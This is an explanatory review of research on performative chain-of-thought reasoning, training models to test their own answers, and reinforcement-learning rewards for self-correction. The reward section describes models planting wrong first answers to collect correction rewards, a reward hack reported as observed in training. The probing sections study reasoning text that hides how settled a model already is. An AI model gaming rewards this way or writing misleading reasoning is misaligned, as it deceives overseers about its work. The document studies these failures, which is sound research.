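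The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec, announced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, groups its guidance under five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. A model that expresses doubt about everything would fail that standard, as would one that never expresses any. The update also drops much of the detailed guidance on style. The Model Spec describes how OpenAI aims for its models to behave, but KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

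### Reading an answer before the model writes it

To count caveats, researchers need many answers that are known to be right or wrong. They can also study a single chain of thought by comparing the doubt in the text with the model's internal state. The reasoning is performative if the text still treats the question as open after the final answer can be predicted from the internal state.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for performative reasoning in two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On four-option multiple-choice questions, they tried three ways of predicting the model's final choice, right or wrong, from each point in its reasoning.

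The first uses a probe, a small program trained to read information from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally for each token. Boppana and colleagues recorded a model's activations while it answered thousands of questions, and noted its final answers. They cut the records off at random points and trained the probe to predict the final answer from the activations before the cut. On new questions, the probe gave a probability for each option after every step. Simple probes that used one token at a time did little better than chance, while the successful ones learned which tokens to weight most heavily across the text so far.

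In forced early answering, the researchers stop the chain of thought partway, prompt the model to answer with a letter, and read the probabilities it gives to A, B, C and D. This method doesn't require a trained probe.

For the third prediction, another model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) reads only the text up to the same point and reports which option the first model has settled on. It can also report that the first model has not settled on any, which discourages it from solving the question itself.

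Suppose the probe and the forced answer both point to B after a tenth of the reasoning, but the text gives no sign of a choice until two-thirds of the way through. For more than half of the text, a reader would think the model was less decided than its activations suggest.

### Easy questions, hard questions and changes of direction

This is roughly what happened on MMLU-Redux, a set of mostly factual questions from many school and university subjects. The probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice well from the start, and the text reader matched them only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved together.

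Boppana and colleagues summarise this with a performativity rate. They plot how accurately each method predicts the final answer as the reasoning progresses, then take the average difference in slope between the internal method and the text reader. A rate near zero means that the text and the internal state become more predictive of the answer at about the same pace.

| Model and questions | Probe against text reader | Forced answer against text reader |
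|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, easier (MMLU-Redux) | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, harder (GPQA-Diamond) | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, easier (MMLU-Redux) | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, harder (GPQA-Diamond) | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is very clear for DeepSeek-R1. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rate on hard questions is still more than half the rate on easy ones, so the text can lag behind the probe even when questions are hard. The measure also compares only slopes, so it would be zero if the probe led the text by a constant margin.

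How hard a question is depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU-Redux test on smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, showed almost no early sign of its answer, and the probe's accuracy rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. The small model has to work out questions that the large model can answer from memory.

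Two of DeepSeek-R1's answers show the difference. Asked what people meant by "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in option B stayed above 90 per cent throughout. On a question about Python, the model's reasoning and the probe both initially favoured an answer that fits version 2 of the language, and the probe's confidence reached 90 per cent. At step 38 the model's reasoning noted that the question specified version 3, and both the text and the probe switched to a different answer.

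Boppana and colleagues then looked at moments when the text changes direction, because a model that wrote "wait, let me reconsider" while internally certain would not be expressing real doubt. They had Gemini mark each step in which DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. They compared 215 chains of thought in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90 per cent or more throughout with 307 others. Changes of direction made up 2.0 per cent of steps in the steadily confident group and 4.5 per cent in the rest. Backtracking alone made up 0.1 per cent of steps in the confident group and 0.3 per cent in the rest.

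A change of direction is useful evidence that the model was not steadily confident, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.25. But that ratio doesn't support the paper's summary that such moments occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in belief. If the chains in both groups were equally long, about 24 per cent of the changes of direction would come from the steadily confident group. The true share is lower if confident chains are shorter.

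The changes of direction also did not reliably coincide with changes in the probe's estimates. The researchers counted a belief shift when the probability of the leading option moved by 20 per cent from one step to the next, then looked for a change of direction within ten steps. DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered twice as often after a shift as in stretches without one on the easier questions, but not on the harder ones. GPT-OSS-120B tended to reconsider before the shift instead. The results varied a good deal with the window size and the threshold. "Wait" is therefore weak evidence that the model found the question uncertain, and weaker evidence that it changed its mind at that moment. Earlier experiments on reflection also found that most such checks end by confirming the answer.

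Boppana and colleagues suggest that the text lags behind because developers train reasoning models mainly on whether the final answer is right. This training does little to encourage a model to indicate early that it has nearly settled on an answer, or to stop writing.

### Two studies that follow the answer step by step

Two papers from May 2026 address the same question using different methods. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied nine models on seven sets of reasoning problems. They used the logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. They counted a model as committed at a step if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, and counted the text as having reached the answer once the correct answer had appeared in it. The two labels agreed on 61.9 per cent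 of steps. In 58.0 per cent of the mismatches they detected, the internal signal had stopped changing while the model was still writing out deliberation.

These figures are harder to interpret than those in *Reasoning Theater*, because Li and colleagues track the correct answer rather than the model's final answer. If a model settles early on a wrong answer, both labels stay at "no" and so agree at every step. Two yes-or-no labels can also agree half the time by chance. Agreement on GPQA-Diamond was fairly high, from 70 to 81 per cent, which fits Boppana and colleagues' result for hard questions. It could also mean that the models often did not get near the right answer at any point.

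Their experiments on the text itself are more informative. When they replaced steps that seemed to come after commitment with text from elsewhere, final accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, less than when they replaced neighbouring or random steps. Cutting the reasoning off at a step that seemed to come after commitment left accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it off at a random step. Part of that gap is to be expected, since Li and colleagues say such steps come after the right answer has become readable. The replacement test is therefore better evidence that the models could do without much of this text.

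A chain of thought can still be useful when its timing is performative. Li and colleagues found that reasoning tended to raise accuracy most on the tasks where the text and the internal signal agreed least, although one set of planning problems accounts for much of that pattern.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, chose much simpler tasks in order to measure commitment exactly. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had to decide, for example, whether the sum of four numbers is even, and to give its verdict in the last of five lines. At every token, the researchers calculated how probable the model made each possible verdict as a continuation:

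δ = log P("yes" continuations) − log P("no" continuations)

They count the model as committed from the first point where δ favours the eventual answer by at least 2 (a probability of about 88 per cent) and keeps favouring it until the answer appears. This happened 17 to 31 tokens before a reader could see the answer, which became visible after about 37 to 54 tokens. The gaps were shorter in a stricter version of the experiment.

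The measure tracks the model's own answer, whether or not that answer is correct, so early commitment doesn't show that the answer is correct. On a task that compared two sums, the model committed early to a wrong verdict in eight cases, on average about 19 tokens before writing it.

The definition works only in hindsight, because nobody can know until the answer arrives that δ will not change sides again. Even a randomly varying quantity would change sides for the last time somewhere before the end, so some lead is expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues say that they are not measuring belief in a general sense.

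### Whether a readable answer is a belief

Being able to read the answer with a probe at the first step does not by itself show that the model already believes it, or that everything the model writes about weighing the options is pretence. Both claims go further than Zhang and colleagues do, and each needs its own support.

A probe trained on thousands of examples could combine clues that the model has not yet combined, just as a doctor who reads a patient's diary might correctly predict that he will refuse surgery before he has thought about it. Forced answering largely meets this objection, because the model itself produces the answer, and it shows the same early lead on easy questions. Zhang and colleagues' δ also comes directly from the model's own probabilities.

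But a forced answer shows what the model would choose if interrupted. A student who has to put down her pen will write her best guess, and on an easy test that guess will usually match what she would have written later, even if she was still thinking. Someone who is 90 per cent sure can have good reason to keep checking. In the Python example, the probe reached 90 per cent on an answer that the model then rejected, so stopping at high confidence would have kept the error.

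Boppana and colleagues can reply that such reversals are rare. When they stopped DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux questions as soon as the probe reached 95 per cent confidence, the model kept 97 per cent of its accuracy and used 68 per cent fewer tokens. So most of the later text was unnecessary on average, though not in every case. In the "New World Order" answer, the text never showed how strongly the model leaned towards B, which is a more serious problem than the continued checking.

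Information can also be present in a model without affecting what it does. Researchers test for this by changing the activations and watching the output. Li and colleagues erased the direction in the activations that corresponds to the correct answer, and in one model this changed whether the final answer was right in up to 55 per cent of cases. That figure comes from only 20 problems and the strongest of several settings. The effect was also largest in the late layers, which are close to the output, so the change may only have corrupted an answer the model had already reached. When Zhang and colleagues pushed the activations towards the other verdict, δ moved slightly but the written answers did not reliably change.

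On the behavioural definition of belief, one degree of confidence has to explain what the model does across many conditions, so reading one answer from one kind of question is far from enough to establish a belief. A better test would take a chain of thought at the point where the probe favours B at 90 per cent and insert good evidence for C. If the final answer shifts about as much as Bayes' rule requires, the model was leaning towards B but still open to correction. If the model ignores the evidence, there is a much stronger case that its belief was settled and its reasoning was performative in a damaging sense.

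The probing studies do support a more limited conclusion, which is that on easy questions, a model's written comparison of the options is poor evidence that it is undecided, just as a blanket caveat is poor evidence that its answer is wrong.

### Signs that a doubt is real

A user or auditor without access to a model's activations can still use its behaviour to test whether a doubt it expresses is real. The test requires several signs together, because a model can easily show any one of them without real doubt.

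A real doubt accompanies wrong answers more often than right ones, even among questions of the same kind. In Sadi and colleagues' experiment, the models were wrong on 57.4 per cent of the specialist questions they answered and 34.0 per cent of the general ones. A model with those error rates could hedge on every specialist question and never on a general one. With equal numbers of each, it would hedge 63 per cent of its wrong answers and 39 per cent of its right ones, a ratio of 1.6, which is not far below the 2.2 that the real models reached. Yet among specialist questions alone, its hedge would be a routine caveat, because it would appear on every answer, right or wrong.

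A real doubt also changes what the model does. The models asked which chief the user meant, but they almost never asked for clarification when the question was complete. The library assistant might open the events calendar, suggest phoning, or turn down a bet that it would take if it were sure. Here too, an observer has to compare doubtful cases with confident ones. A model that opens the calendar after every answer may catch errors, but the habit isn't evidence of doubt. Agents also sometimes act against the probabilities they state, so an observer has to look at their actions as well as their words.

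Finally, real doubt changes with the evidence. If an experimenter changes what the library's calendar lists, the assistant's caveats and confidence should change too. The model that hedges by topic would fail this test because its caveat would stay the same. In Hills's medical question, an experimenter could replace the Glianorex disorder with a documented disease. If the model's doubt about the invented disorder was real, the model should no longer suggest that the condition is fictional.

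## Training by imitation of disconfirming tests

One way to get a model to test its answers unprompted is to prompt it for such tests, save its responses, and train it to give the same responses without the prompt. This is a form of distillation, training a model to imitate text from another model or from itself under a special prompt. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri and colleagues tried this with Wason's number game, using prompts they adapted from two experiments on people.

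### Where the two prompts come from

The first prompt is called Think-in-Opposites. Branchini, Burro and Bianchi (2023), in *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process*, taught the method to half of 120 people before they played the game. They explained it with shapes to avoid giving hints about numbers. If the example shows three straight-sided shapes, the player tries three with curved sides. If those also fit the rule, straight sides don't matter, and the player moves on to another property. With this training, 78 per cent of people found Wason's rule within three guesses, compared with 37 per cent without it.

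The training also made people list the properties of 2-4-6, which might have helped by itself. Branchini, Bianchi and Burro (2025), in *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason’s rule-discovery task*, therefore added a group who listed properties but tested triples that shared them. Only 38 per cent of this group succeeded, so listing was not enough. In the other two groups, 47 and 22 out of 60 people succeeded, exactly as in the 2023 study, so the two papers may not be independent evidence. People who used opposites also tested fewer triples before each guess than untrained people, which suggests they chose better tests.

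The Dual-Goal version of the game has two rules, DAX and MED, where MED covers every triple that doesn't fit DAX. Tweney, Doherty and colleagues (1980) arrived at it after other ideas had failed. They easily persuaded people to try to disconfirm their guesses, but people didn't find the rule any more efficiently. Teaching people to consider several hypotheses at each step made them worse. Gale and Ball (2006), in *Dual-goal facilitation in Wason's 2–4–6 task*, give success rates of about 20 per cent with one rule and over 60 per cent with two.

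It is not obvious why the second rule helps. In a follow-up experiment that was published before the original, *Contrast-Class Cues and Dual Goal Facilitation in Wason's 2-4-6 Task* (Gale and Ball, 2005), 43 students played the two-rule version and each tested exactly ten triples. Of those who received 6-4-2 as an example of MED, 74 per cent found the DAX rule, compared with only 20 per cent of those who received 4-4-4. Yet, as Wason noted, 6-4-2 can't refute the usual first guess. A falling triple probably helps by drawing attention to the fact that 2-4-6 rises, so that the player can think of "rising numbers" as a rule in its own right. Both prompts may therefore help people think of the right hypothesis as much as they help them test the wrong one.

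### The number game with language models

Jhaveri and colleagues replaced Wason's single rule with sets of four. Each starting triple fits all four rules in its set, and any of them can be the hidden one. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of three". The model states a guess, tests a triple, learns whether the triple fits the hidden rule, and guesses again, for 45 turns. It gets no feedback on its guesses. A game counts as solved if any guess matched the hidden rule, even if the model later dropped it, so the score measures whether the model ever guessed the rule, not whether it knew the guess was right.

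Eight models played 80 test games under each prompt. Three of them, from the Qwen3 family, played both with and without their thinking mode (a long chain of thought before each reply), which makes eleven settings. All eight are well behind current models.

The Think-in-Opposites prompt told the model to pick one feature of the example and test a triple that was opposite in that respect. It also told the model to test triples that contradicted its current idea, which went a little beyond the human training. Under Dual-Goal, the model had to state both a DAX and a MED rule at each guess.

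| Average success | Ordinary prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six settings with thinking mode | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five settings without it | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The paper's headline figure, a rise from 42 to 56 per cent, averages the two prompts over the six settings with thinking mode. Over all eleven settings, the average rises from about 32 to 39 per cent. Without thinking mode, Dual-Goal made models slightly worse, and neither prompt reliably changed the ratio of incompatible to compatible tests.

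GPT-4o's games suggest the reason is that better tests won't help a model much if it learns nothing from the results. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o found the rule in 9 of 80 games, every time with its first guess, before it had tested anything.

With thinking mode on, the prompts usually made models write more, but the extra reasoning does not fully explain the improvement. Under Dual-Goal, Qwen3-14B's success rate rose from 34 to 58 per cent while it wrote almost the same amount per turn.

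The two prompts also helped with different rules. Averaged over the settings with thinking mode, Dual-Goal raised success on rules about sign, such as "all negative", from 14 to 72 per cent, while Think-in-Opposites raised it only to 26. On rules about number properties, such as "all prime", Dual-Goal lowered success from 65 to 57 per cent. Describing the triples that don't fit may lead a model to consider whether numbers are positive or negative, which it otherwise overlooks. If so, part of the benefit again comes from generating the right rule.

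### Training the model to do without the prompt

A prompt helps only when someone supplies it. To build the behaviour into the model, Jhaveri and colleagues used only Think-in-Opposites, because Dual-Goal changes the format of the answers. They proceeded in four steps:

1. A teacher model plays 1,600 training games under the Think-in-Opposites prompt. The teacher can be a larger model or the student itself.
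2. The researchers collect every test from these games, 72,000 in all, together with the reasoning the teacher wrote before it.
3. They replace the special instructions at the start of each game with the ordinary ones.
4. They train the student to write the teacher's reasoning and test when it sees the game so far under the ordinary instructions.

The researchers kept unsolved games as well as solved ones, along with tests the teacher ran after finding the rule. They wanted to teach the student how to explore, not which rules to guess, and an unsolved game can still contain good tests. But supervised fine-tuning only teaches the student to imitate, so it gives a pointless test as much weight as a decisive one.

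The students then played with rules that had not appeared in training. The table also shows their results on the Blicket task, a second game none of them had trained on.

| Model | Number game: success | Number game: incompatible to compatible tests | Blicket task: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 21% | 0.15 | 32% |
| Same, with the special prompt | 36% | 0.35 | 40% |
| Trained on its own opposites tests | 35% | 0.31 | 34% |
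| Trained on the 32B model's ordinary tests | 44% | 0.22 | 36% |
| Trained on the 32B model's opposites tests | 59% | 0.38 | 38% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 41% | 0.14 | 57% |
| Same, with the special prompt | 61% | 0.54 | 86% |
| Trained on its own opposites tests | 64% | 0.33 | 77% |

On the number game, each model that trained on its own tests did about as well without the prompt as it had with the prompt. The 32B model's gain was statistically significant, and the 8B model's narrowly missed significance. The 32B model matched its prompted success with a much lower ratio of incompatible tests, so success must depend on more than that ratio.

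The row for the 32B model's ordinary tests is the most useful control. The 32B model wrote those tests without being told to think in opposites, and training the 8B model on them still doubled its success, with no significant change in its ratio. So much of the improvement can come from copying a stronger player, or just from practice at the game. The further rise from 44 to 59 per cent is better evidence that thinking in opposites itself helps. The study has no such control for models that learned from their own tests, because none of them was trained on tests it had produced under the ordinary prompt.

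### Transfer to a machine and to mathematics

In the Blicket task, certain objects, called blickets, can switch on a machine. Depending on the game, the machine needs at least one blicket, all of them or exactly one. The model places objects on the machine, sees whether it switches on, and has to name the blickets and the rule. If the model believes that objects 0 and 1 are both necessary, placing object 0 alone could prove it wrong.

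The 32B model's success rate on this task rose from 57 to 77 per cent after training on the number game, a sign that it had learned something more general than how to pick numbers. It still fell short of the 86 per cent that the untrained model reached with a Think-in-Opposites prompt written for the task. None of the 8B students improved significantly.

The pattern was reversed in mathematics. The models attempted competition problems from AIME 2025 and a harder set called BeyondAIME, with up to five retries after a wrong answer. The 8B model's score rose from 33 to 60 per cent on AIME 2025 and from 30 to 40 per cent on BeyondAIME after it trained on its own opposites tests. Both gains were statistically significant. The 32B model's score rose from 73 to 80 per cent on AIME 2025 and from 52 to 54 per cent on BeyondAIME, but neither gain was significant.

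AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the 8B model went from solving 10 to solving 18. The reported p-value of 0.0386 is consistent with the trained model solving ten problems that the untrained model missed and missing two that the untrained model solved.

This result is less relevant to looking for evidence than it seems. The researchers told the model whenever its answer was wrong and asked it to find the mistake. The model never had to recognize on its own that an answer might be wrong, which is the hard part for the library assistant. It also never reconsidered a right answer, so it had no chance to change one to a wrong answer.

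The score is cumulative too. A problem counts as solved if any of the six attempts is right. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem at each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)⁶

Raising p from 6.5 to 14 per cent would then raise the final score from 33 to 60 per cent. Greater variety would also help, since a model that repeats one wrong answer six times gains nothing from its retries. Jhaveri and colleagues want models to try another approach after a failure, and the training may have taught them to vary their answers more. But a student that had practised any long game with feedback might have improved as much, and the mathematics test did not include one for comparison.

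To test whether a model looks for evidence against its answer on its own, researchers would not tell it whether that answer was right. The model would answer, decide whether to check, and submit a final answer. The researchers would then count the wrong answers it corrected and the right answers it changed to wrong ones.

### Whether the student learns the reason for a test

A student model that imitates disconfirming tests might learn why such a test is worth running, or only what one looks like. When Tweney and colleagues told people to try to disconfirm their guesses about a rule, people picked up the habit but didn't find the rule any more efficiently. The student also imitates the teacher's reasoning, which may help, but it can learn to repeat that reasoning as a stock phrase.

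A check by Jhaveri and colleagues shows that models, too, can run more disconfirming tests without succeeding much more often. They gave three Qwen3 models a list of candidate rules, told them that all were equally likely, and allowed only four tests. Think-in-Opposites roughly doubled the ratio of incompatible tests for the 14B and 32B models, but the 14B model's success rate stayed at 79 per cent and the 32B model's rose only from 77 to 79 per cent. The researchers suggest that the game had become too easy for exploration to matter much. But the models still lost about a fifth of their games, and four yes-or-no answers can in principle distinguish up to 16 rules, so the models might have won some of those games with better tests.

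An experiment on the trained students could settle the question by varying which kind of test is informative. Suppose the student guesses that the rule is "even numbers rising by two", and the experimenter says that only one other rule is possible.

- If the other rule is "any rising numbers", then, as in the earlier example, 1-2-3 is worth a full bit of information and 4-6-8 is worth nothing.
- If the other rule is "even numbers rising by two that end in a multiple of three", then 1-2-3 is worth nothing, because it fits neither rule, and 4-6-8 is worth a full bit.

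A student that had learned the reason for the tests would switch to 4-6-8 in the second case, while one that had learned only their form would keep choosing triples that clash with its guess. The experimenter should score the tests by expected information gain, because the ratio would favour the student that had learned only the form. The experiment should also include students trained on ordinary tests and students trained on tests from a prompt that only lists properties, as Branchini and colleagues did with people.

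### Training against social bias

In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) also trained models on techniques that psychologists had developed for people, but their aim was to reduce prejudice. They adapted five techniques. In one, the model recognises a stereotype, imagines a person who defies it, and fills in details about that person. In the others, it replaces the stereotype with a fairer statement, looks for facts about the individual, takes that individual's point of view, or recalls a good experience with a member of the group. A larger model wrote example responses to biased statements, and each training run used 500 of these examples.

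Training alone reduced measured bias only modestly. Guided revision, in which the model answers and then applies one of the techniques to its own answer, reduced it much more, with or without training. Training on examples about gender also reduced bias about other characteristics, by up to 14.8 per cent.

These techniques resemble considering the opposite, but they don't train a model to look for evidence. In one training example, a company refuses to promote non-binary employees, and the response imagines a successful non-binary leader called Zephyr. Because Zephyr is invented, the model gets no new information from the example. In the number game, by contrast, the model can't know the result of its test in advance, and the result can show that its guess is wrong. Every biased statement in Raj and colleagues' training data is a stereotype, and every response rejects it. That suits their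 purpose, because a stereotype is a bad basis for judging an individual, but a model could learn to reject any statement of that form without weighing it.

The scores can't rule this out. Two of the five bias tests measure how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its counterpart. The ideal score is 50 per cent, so choosing at random would earn a perfect result. Accuracy on separate reasoning questions did not fall after training, which counts against a general loss of ability. But Raj and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a model now handles social information differently or has only become better at producing answers that score well. A useful control would mix in true statements about groups, such as that women live longer than men on average, and check whether the model accepts them.

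## Rewarding corrected answers and useful criticism

A student model that imitates good transcripts also imitates the pointless tests in them. Reinforcement learning can avoid this by rewarding only the results of the model's criticism. The developer then has to choose which results to reward, and a model can exploit the most obvious choices.

### Rewards that a model can exploit

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, can criticise each answer, and then answers again. If it reviews its work honestly, it gets 70 right at first, criticises 20 answers that look doubtful, and corrects 10 of them without making any right answer wrong. It could instead criticise every answer and change none. Or it could write a wrong answer to every question, criticise it, and then give the answer it would otherwise have given first. It could also think harder at the start, get 80 right, and repeat every answer.

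| What the model does | 1 point per criticism | 1 point per corrected answer | 1 point per right final answer | 1 point per right answer, first or final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews honestly | 20 | 10 | 80 | 150 |
| Criticises everything, changes nothing | 100 | 0 | 70 | 140 |
| Plants errors, then removes them | 100 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Thinks harder first, then repeats itself | 0 | 0 | 80 | 160 |

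Rewarding criticism trains the model to write routine caveats. When training rewards corrections instead, the model gets seven times as much reward for planting an error and then correcting it as for reviewing its work honestly. The model doesn't have to plan this, because training makes wrong first answers more common if the highest-reward runs happen to begin with them. Abbasloo and Cheng report in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) that they have seen this exploit with their own training code.

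Rewarding both the first answer and the corrected one removes the incentive to make deliberate errors and then fix them. But the model then gets the most reward by answering everything correctly at the start, which is good for the user but gives the model no practice at correcting itself.

### SCoRe

SCoRe, a method that Kumar and colleagues published in 2024, tries to reward correction without encouraging the model to plant errors so that it can fix them. They chose reinforcement learning because fine-tuning on examples of correction had worked badly. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) recounts two problems they found with fine-tuning: the mistakes in the examples stop resembling the ones the model makes, and the model can fall into a single habit, such as barely changing its answer.

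In SCoRe, the model answers a question, reads that its solution might contain an error, and answers again without being told whether its first answer was right. Abbasloo and Cheng rebuilt SCoRe to compare it with their own method, and their version of SCoRe trains the model in two stages.

In the first stage, only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. The penalty stops the model from earning more by improving its first answer and copying it, so it has to get better at the second attempt.

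In the second stage, each right answer earns a point, which gives the model a reason to keep its first answers good. The second answer also earns a bonus of 10 × (r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Copying the first answer earns no bonus, which discourages the model from falling back on it.

With the bonus, the total reward for the two answers is r₁ + r₂ + 10(r₂ − r₁) = 11r₂ − 9r₁. A wrong answer followed by a right one earns 11 points, while two right answers earn only 2, so in principle the model again has an incentive to make mistakes on purpose in its first answer. Only the habits learned in the first stage and a much weaker penalty for straying from the original model counteract this incentive.

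In Abbasloo and Cheng's runs, first answers improved anyway, with average accuracy on nine benchmarks rising from 53.3 to 55.3 per cent for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0 to 32.9 per cent for Gemma-2 9B. However, Gemma's first answers fell short of the 37 per cent that other kinds of training reached. The bonus may be partly responsible, but the first stage also held those answers back for half of the training.

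### Counterfactual Self-Questioning

*Counterfactual Self-Questioning for Stable Policy Optimization in Language Models* (Parab, 2026) rewards useful criticism more directly. The model solves a problem, then asks "What if this step is wrong?" about the earliest step that looks doubtful, and writes an alternative solution. An alternative earns 1 point if its answer is right, and another 0.7 if the first answer was wrong. It loses 0.2 for faults such as changing the problem.

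This scheme doesn't reward a model for planting errors to correct later. Training compares each solution's own reward with the average for the same problem, so a wrong first answer gets none of the 0.7 points given to its replacement.

The scheme teaches the model much less when the original answer was right, since the 0.7 points are then unavailable. An alternative solution that reaches the same answer still earns 1 point and one that reaches a different answer earns nothing, so the model has some incentive to keep a right answer. But if every solution to a problem is right, they all score the same and training on that problem changes nothing. The scheme also doesn't reward the model for concluding that an answer needs no criticism, and the prompt asks for a likely wrong step even when there isn't one. The model could therefore learn to question every answer, and the 0.7 points would not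 discourage this.

The results are also modest. In the abstract, Parab claims improvements of 6.7 to 12.4 points over ordinary step-by-step answers, but the tables show gains of 0.2 to 2.7 points on GSM8K. With two critical questions per problem, Qwen2-0.5B rose from 8.4 to 10.8 per cent. With one question per problem, Llama-3.2-3B rose from 59.7 to 59.9 per cent, or about two more problems out of 1,319.

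Even the larger gains may have little to do with criticism. Parab calls the method "verifier-free", but its rewards depend on the correct answers, and practice with correct answers can improve a model even without critiques. The paper describes its baseline in one place as a model without reinforcement learning and in another as one trained the same way without critiques, so it is unclear whether the comparison accounts for this effect. Training with two questions per problem also takes about four times the resources of ordinary fine-tuning.

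Most of the gain remained when the trained models answered without self-questioning, which suggests that training improved their first answers. Parab's update formula is consistent with this explanation, because it makes a successful alternative more likely as a direct response to the problem.

Parab measured the criticism itself. With one question per problem, Llama-3.2-1B identified the first wrong step 58 per cent of the time. With two, at least one question identified it 74 per cent of the time. But two independent questions that each succeed 58 per cent of the time would do so 82 per cent of the time, so the increase doesn't show that the questions were better. Parab also gives no figure for the untrained model.

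### Training a model to argue against its own answer

Abbasloo and Cheng train a different skill, which is deciding whether a criticism is right. Their method, Self-Disagreement, has four steps:

1. The model answers a question.
2. In a separate context, the same model argues against that answer, even if it looks correct, and proposes its own. It does not see the correct answer.
3. The model returns to its first role, reads the opposing case and gives a verdict on whether the opposing answer is correct.
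4. It gives a final answer.

A program checks both answers and the verdict. The model earns 1 point for a right first answer, 0.4 for a right verdict and 1 for a right final answer. A right final answer earns 2 points if both the first answer and the opposing one were wrong, because the model then has to find the right answer by itself. The model loses half a point for abandoning a right answer, and half a point for ending on a wrong answer after a valid challenge.

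Under this reward, a model gains nothing by planting an error in its first answer. A model that keeps a right answer against a wrong challenge can earn 2.4 points. A model that starts with a wrong answer can earn 2.4 if the opposing case is also wrong, but only 1.4 if the opposing case is right. First answers improved during training.

The opposing case receives no reward, so the method doesn't directly train the model to criticise well. During training, the opposing case reached the right answer on 38 per cent of the questions that the model had first got wrong, and a wrong answer on 57 per cent of those it had first got right. Because the model must argue against its first answer even when that answer is right, it has to learn when to ignore the opposing case.

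Abbasloo and Cheng trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B on questions of medium difficulty. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same questions with other rewards. One version was rewarded only for a correct first answer. Another reviewed its answer and tried again, and was penalized for abandoning a correct one. A third also had to say whether its first answer was correct. All the models, including SCoRe, were then given an opposing case that they had written themselves. The table gives average accuracy on nine benchmarks, which include competition mathematics, science and programming.

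| Training | Qwen3-8B: first answer | Qwen3-8B: after opposition | Gemma-2 9B: first answer | Gemma-2 9B: after opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 50.0% | 27.0% | 19.9% |
| First answer only | 54.1% | 50.1% | 37.0% | 23.1% |
| Revision without opposition | 54.2% | 50.8% | 36.9% | 28.5% |
| Verdict on its own answer, then revision | 54.9% | 52.4% | 37.1% | 29.3% |
| SCoRe | 55.3% | 53.2% | 32.9% | 31.5% |
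| Self-Disagreement | 55.6% | 55.9% | 36.9% | 37.8% |

Self-Disagreement training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy after opposition by 5.9 points. Of these, 2.3 points come from better first answers. The other 3.6 come almost entirely from the trained model no longer losing accuracy when it reads its own objections. Gemma gained 17.9 points, with 9.9 from better first answers and 8.0 from its response to opposition.

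### Whether opposition improves a second attempt

The trained Qwen3-8B was right 55.6 per cent of the time before generating an argument against its own answer and 55.9 per cent afterwards. For Gemma, the figures were 36.9 and 37.8 per cent. Someone who just wants a right answer would therefore gain very little from this step, and would have to wait for the model to generate two more pieces of text.

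The comparison with SCoRe is also imperfect because SCoRe trains a model to recheck its answer without an opposing argument, but the test made it read one and give a verdict. Abbasloo and Cheng found that removing the request for a verdict did not help the other versions. But the opposing argument was still new to those versions, and the paper gives no benchmark results for SCoRe's second attempt under its own prompt. The results therefore show that practice with opposing arguments helps a model handle them, but not that it is a better way to train unprompted correction.

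A fairer test of judgment gives every model the same first answers and the same challenges. Abbasloo and Cheng did this with 327 questions and 17 challengers, from small open models to recent commercial ones.

| Model | Kept right answers against wrong challenges | Accepted right challenges to wrong answers | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 53.4% | 84.0% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, SCoRe | 49.6% | 88.3% | 68.9% |
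| Qwen3-8B, Self-Disagreement | 89.4% | 58.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-2 9B, untrained | 24.8% | 93.2% | 59.0% |
| Gemma-2 9B, SCoRe | 31.9% | 93.1% | 62.5% |
| Gemma-2 9B, Self-Disagreement | 89.4% | 63.0% | 76.2% |

The average corresponds to the balanced accuracy that Bui used, so a model can't raise it just by accepting fewer challenges. It rose by 5.1 points for Qwen and 17.2 for Gemma, so both models became better at telling correct challenges from incorrect ones. But they also became less likely to change their answers when challenged. After training, Qwen rejected about 42 per cent of the correct challenges to its wrong answers, up from 16 per cent, which is a serious drawback in a model meant to look for evidence against its conclusions.

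Developers can adjust the balance between accepting valid challenges and keeping right answers. When Abbasloo and Cheng raised the penalty for resisting valid challenges from 0.5 to 2, Qwen accepted valid challenges 6.5 percentage points more often and kept its right answers 5.3 points less often, so the average of the two rates hardly changed.

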